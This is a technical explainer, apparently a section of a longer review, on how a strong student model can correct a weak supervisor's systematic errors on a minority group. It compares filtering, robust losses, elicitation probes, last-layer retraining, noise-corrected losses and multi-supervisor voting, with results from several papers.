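Another comparison suggests that a student can improve on the minority group without discarding its examples. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also tried the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which keeps every example. With biased supervisors, its relative improvement in worst-group accuracy was about 28.7%, close to the 32.15% for Enhanced-W2S. Its improvement in average accuracy was about 1.8%, much smaller than the 7.7% for Enhanced-W2S.

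Neither the main results nor the appendices give accuracy for each group separately. A rise in worst-group accuracy is good evidence that the student classifies some minority images better, but it doesn't show how many of the supervisor's errors on minority images the student still copies, or how much accuracy it lost on majority images.

The remedy also uses somewhat more information than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues chose q and the share of examples to keep by searching over several values, and they describe a validation set made from a fifth of the balanced, correctly labelled test data. If the search used that set, true labels on minority images influenced the settings. For biased supervisors with balanced data, they also limited the search to keeping at most 60% of the examples, so that selection would filter out the minority. Someone applying the same rule elsewhere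 would have to know that the supervisor was biased and that the unlabelled data were balanced.

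## What can make a student correct errors on a minority group?

Enhanced-W2S is one of many possible remedies, which differ in what information they add to the weak labels. Some add none, while others add the student's prior knowledge, some true labels, each group's error rate, or labels from other supervisors. If labels are plentiful, the student can correct random errors without added information. But when most of a minority group's labels are wrong, the student needs information beyond the labels to tell that they are wrong.

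### Filtering, robust losses and regularization

Burns and colleagues tried many standard remedies in preliminary experiments. In one, they trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same in language tasks and chess.

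The square law for random errors predicts something similar. Under this law, the value of a set of labels is its size times (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the error rate. A filter that keeps a tenth of the labels therefore helps only if it raises the second factor more than tenfold. At 60% accuracy that factor is 0.04, so a filter that left only correct labels would raise it 25-fold. At 75% the factor is 0.25, and the same filter would only quadruple it. Even a perfect filter that keeps a tenth of the labels would help only if accuracy before filtering were below about 66%, or below about 72% if it keeps a fifth.

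Filtering by confidence may not remove group-dependent errors, even with well-calibrated labels. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with a confidence of 90% were right. But calibration only describes the average accuracy of labels with the same confidence. The background supervisor would be perfectly calibrated if it gave all 10,000 of its labels a confidence of 95%, and a confidence filter could not then separate the 500 wrong ones from the rest.

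A supervisor can even be more confident when it is wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined the scores of a network trained on Waterbirds. The score for a whole picture was close to the score for its background alone plus the score for its bird alone. Suppose a supervisor adds up its evidence in this way, with positive numbers for "waterbird", and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. With invented scores, three pictures of gulls might come out like this:

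| Gull in front of | Background | Bird | Total | Weak label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | +4 | +1 | +5 | waterbird (right) | 99% |
| A misty lake | +1 | +1 | +2 | waterbird (right) | 88% |
| Dense forest | −5 | +1 | −4 | landbird (wrong) | 98% |

The supervisor's confidence mostly reflects how clear the background is, so it is high on images with a clear background, even when labeling by background gives the wrong answer. A 95% confidence filter therefore removes the lake image but keeps the forest image. If the supervisor gave the bird more weight, it would be less sure when the bird and background conflicted, and filtering would remove some of its errors.

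Burns and colleagues also tried generalized cross-entropy, the noise-robust loss that Enhanced-W2S uses, and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They found no significant gain from stronger weight decay, from dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) or from LoRA (which limits how much training can change each layer). Adding random errors to the weak labels made students worse at imitating the supervisor, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

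They did not tune these methods thoroughly, and they measured average accuracy rather than accuracy by group. They also point out that their students were already poor at imitating the weak labels, so regularization could matter more for a student that fits those labels easily. A student that represents backgrounds well would fit them easily. In the two-feature example, though, a penalty on large weights helped only when the bird was the more salient feature.

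Most of these methods depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones. This is usually true of random errors but often not of errors that follow a background rule.

### Relying on what the student already knows

The auxiliary confidence loss includes the student's own answers in the training target. Two other approaches use no weak labels on the hard task. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to extract a pretrained model's own judgement of what is true without any labels. *Easy-to-hard generalization* trains the model on true labels for an easy task, in the hope that what it learns carries over to a hard one.

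Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on data in which some other feature is more salient than truth. They mostly used the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. Some methods prompted the model directly or showed it examples it had labelled itself. Others trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. One unsupervised probe uses a direction along which a claim gets opposite, confident scores when it is marked true and when it is marked false. Another uses the direction in which the true-marked and false-marked versions of a claim differ most. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on simple comparisons of numbers.

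In one test the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem from the dataset GSM8K. Canavan and colleagues gave one of the two solutions, picked at random, an extra feature:

| Extra feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | fell by more than 10 points |
| Unusual punctuation | less than 5 points |
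| Past or future tense | less than 2 points |

The professor's opinion did the most damage, presumably because it was the most salient of the three to the model. But it was uncorrelated with the right answer, and a background that matches the bird 95% of the time would be harder to reject.

Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with ratings from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of up to 256 probes. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from most methods matched the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness.

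Ensembling helped with the political statements, but no method did reliably well across the tests. Adding true labels from the easy task to an unsupervised method did not solve the problem either. Some of the ensembles weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the others. This is a weakness when most of the probes respond to the same salient feature, because their consensus will respond to it too.

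The models also had trouble with rare cases. Canavan and colleagues asked them to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those data, exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Malicious commands are a rare class rather than a minority group in which a shortcut fails, but in both cases the training data contain few examples of the distinction the model should learn.

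They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics. A student's confidence is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, which matters for any remedy that selects examples by confidence.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training. Weak labels might have helped if the supervisor usually judged facts correctly, because the labels would have shown the student that the task was to judge facts rather than politics. But if the supervisor judged statements by their political leaning, its labels would have reinforced that feature, which already dominated.

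Researchers can also make a task more salient without labels. Before weak-to-strong training on chat preferences, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But like pretraining, this training may also make a misleading feature more salient.

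### True labels from the right group

If a student already represents the bird but gives the background too much weight, it only needs new weights on the features it has. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this remedy, *last-layer retraining*, on networks trained in the ordinary way. They kept every layer except the last unchanged and fitted a new last layer to a small set of correctly labelled examples. They balanced this set by cutting each group down to the size of the smallest.

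Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually go with a contradiction. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, whatever demographic groups they mention. Accuracy changed as follows:

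| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The original networks had trained on true labels, so these results do not directly show the effect of training on weak ones, but one further experiment comes close. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every minority image from the Waterbirds training data, trained a network on the rest and retrained its last layer on balanced data. The retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. The background supervisor labels every majority image correctly, so it would have given this network the same labels. A student can evidently learn the supervisor's rule from such labels and still have features good enough for last-layer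 retraining to replace that rule.

The experiment did not test a network that was also trained on wrong labels for minority images. Training on those labels rewards a network for ignoring the bird, and might damage the features themselves.

The method also depends on the student's pretraining. When the Waterbirds network started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet, retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, because the set was far too small for the network to learn visual features.

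The mix of groups in the new data also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that last-layer retraining does not improve on ordinary training when the new data have the same mix of groups as the old. Some versions that seemed to work without balanced groups gained mainly from steps that balanced the groups indirectly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) finds in medical data that a network can remain susceptible to spurious features even after its performance on the worst group improves.

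Burns and colleagues ran a related test on features learned from weak labels. They compared three ways of using true labels, averaged over several language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with true labels on the original pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels | 82% |

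Training on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the original model's probe and full training on true labels, and the result clearly beat ordinary weak-to-strong training. Even flawed labels can therefore make the right answer easier to read from a student's features. But the test measured feature quality, not how few true labels would be enough, and it did not evaluate groups separately.

### Why a few minority labels can be worth so much

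Suppose a student has to choose between the bird rule and the background rule, and 95% of its new labels are right. Each new label for a gull in a forest is then 19 times as likely to be "waterbird" if the bird rule is true as if the background rule is true. Three "waterbird" labels for such gulls favour the bird rule by 19³ to one, or 6,859 to one. Majority labels don't change the odds, however many there are.

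A real student chooses among far more than two rules, so it needs more than three labels. Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that lets the new last layer drop irrelevant features, because their balanced sets are small relative to the number of features. Still, the smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has only 56 images, so a set balanced to that size has 224 images across the four groups.

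If one adds the new true labels to the 10,000 weak labels, more than 500 of them must be on minority images to outnumber the 500 wrong labels there. Retraining the last layer on the true labels alone avoids this problem, because the weak labels then affect only the features.

The difficulty is finding the right examples. A random sample would have to be as large as the entire Waterbirds training set to include, on average, 56 waterbirds on land. That is far more than the few hundred clean labels that Li and Cai's theory requires for choosing a good mixture of supervisors.

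True labels from outside the minority group may not help correct errors on it. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles. This improved the models' average performance over all the test puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. People can often check easy cases with less effort, but those cases may contain little evidence about the errors that need correcting.

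### Knowing how often each group's labels are wrong

With group-dependent errors, someone may know which group each example belongs to and how often its labels are wrong. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use this knowledge to correct the loss. If the supervisor flips a share ρ of a group's labels, and equally often in both directions, the corrected loss for an example from that group is

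[(1 − ρ) · loss(weak label) − ρ · loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ρ).

For a group with 40% errors, this is three times the loss for the weak label minus twice the loss for the opposite one. The result looks odd for any single example, but on average it equals the loss for the true label. Let A be the loss for the true label and B the loss for the wrong one. In 60% of cases the corrected loss is 3A − 2B, and in 40% it is 3B − 2A. The average is

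0.6(3A − 2B) + 0.4(3B − 2A) = A.

With the right rate for each group, the student in the two-feature example would learn y, the bird, and give the background no weight. But the large multipliers make training noisier, so the correction still needs the extra data that the square law describes.

The formula also works when most of a group's labels are wrong. At ρ = 0.6, the multipliers change sign, and the student in effect learns from the opposite label. For the background supervisor's minority, where ρ is 1, the formula reverses every label. It fails only when ρ is exactly one half, because the labels then carry no information.

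Wang, Liu and Levy rule out such reversals by assuming that a group's two error rates, one for each true class, add up to less than 1. Under that assumption, only one of the two possible worlds remains. One of the rates can still exceed one half, as long as the label "positive" is more common among true positives than among true negatives.

They tested the correction by adding errors to five datasets that they treated as correctly labelled. In one, a simple classifier predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The data had four groups by race and sex, each with its own pair of error rates between 10% and 55%:

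| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 66.0% |
| Labels with added errors, no correction | 53.7% |
| Same, corrected with the true error rates | 65.7% |
| Same, corrected with estimated error rates | 58.8% |

In one of the more favourable cases, correcting with the exact error rates recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, while correcting with estimated rates recovered less than half. On a small credit dataset, correcting with the exact rates lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 68.5%.

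All of these classifiers also had to meet a fairness constraint that equalized certain error rates between groups, which probably made the uncorrected one worse. In a separate test on income data, Wang, Liu and Levy flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's unchanged. They then required the classifier to find the same share of each group's high earners, as judged by these labels. Because of the errors in the women's labels, this constraint lowered accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%.

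Their procedure for estimating error rates trains a classifier on the noisy labels and counts the labels it confidently contradicts. This can work when most labels in each group are right. If 60% of a minority's labels are wrong, a classifier that learns the group separately predicts the wrong answer and contradicts the 40% that are right. The estimated error rate would then be about 40%, and the correction would reinforce the mistake.

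True labels can prevent this. If 60% of the minority group's labels were wrong and someone checked 100 of them at random, there would be only about a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that most of the group's labels were correct. The corrected loss could then use all the group's weak labels, including the unchecked ones.

Knowing the groups without their error rates is less useful, and can be harmful. Methods that give extra weight to the group on which the student does worst work well with true labels. But if the weak label for a gull in a forest is wrong, a student that classifies the gull correctly would appear to have made an error, and such a method would train it harder on the wrong label.

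### Adding supervisors

Several supervisors can supply the missing information if they make different mistakes. Suppose three supervisors label the same 10,000 bird pictures, each is right 95% of the time, and the student trains on the majority vote. The outcome depends on how their errors overlap:

| The three supervisors | Wrong after the vote | Of these, on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All recognise birds, with independent random errors | 73 | 4 |
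| All judge by background | 500 | 500 |
| Two judge by background, one recognises birds with random errors | 500 | 500 |
| One judges by background, one by colour, one by size | 73 | 49 |

A majority vote among the three supervisors removes most of the independent random errors, though a student with plenty of data would have averaged those out anyway. The vote changes nothing when all three supervisors share a shortcut, and if only one of them recognises birds, the other two outvote it.

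The last row assumes that background, colour and size mislead independently, each on 5% of the pictures. The vote is then wrong only where at least two features mislead. The error rate on unusual backgrounds falls from 100% for the background supervisor to about 10%. The vote is still always wrong on a smaller minority of pictures, such as those of unusually coloured gulls in a forest.

In RAVEN, a method by Jeon and colleagues, the student learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The training target is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions. The student first trains with equal weights on examples that all the supervisors label the same. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, in both cases to bring the student's predictions closer to the target.

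They tested it on photographs from wildlife cameras, tissue samples and satellite images. The supervisors were small image networks that had trained on data from other places, hospitals or periods, and the student was a much larger pretrained network. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

| Supervision | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 46.8% | 0.02 |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.7% | 0.10 |
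| Three supervisors, learned weights | 51.5% | 0.16 |

Jeon and colleagues report that the last step improved performance gap recovered (PGR) by 55% relative to the equal-weight result, but most of the gap remained. The learned weights usually favoured the most accurate supervisor, even though the student never saw a true label.

These supervisors differed only in the random numbers that started their training. When Jeon and colleagues used supervisors with three different network designs, PGR was 0.03 with equal weights and 0.10 with learned weights. With supervisors trained on different locations, hospitals or periods, learned weights raised PGR from 0.05 to 0.10. None of the experiments deliberately gave the supervisors different spurious features, so they do not test the case in the last row of the voting table.

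Learned weights may also fail to handle shared or simple shortcuts. The training loss is low when the student can predict the target, so minimizing it shifts weight towards supervisors whose labels are predictable. Random errors reduce a supervisor's weight because no student can predict them. But a student that represents both birds and backgrounds can predict a background supervisor's labels perfectly. Given that supervisor and another that recognised birds but made random errors, the student could bring its loss to zero by giving all the weight to the background supervisor. The warm-up might counteract this if the supervisors relied on different features, since they would then disagree on most of the misleading pictures, but it would still keep any error that all of them shared.

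Disagreement between supervisors can also help people decide which examples to check. The background, colour and size supervisors do not all agree on about 1,425 of the 10,000 pictures. Checking those pictures would find all but about one of the vote's 73 errors. Three supervisors that all labelled by background would never disagree, so this method would flag none of their 500 errors.
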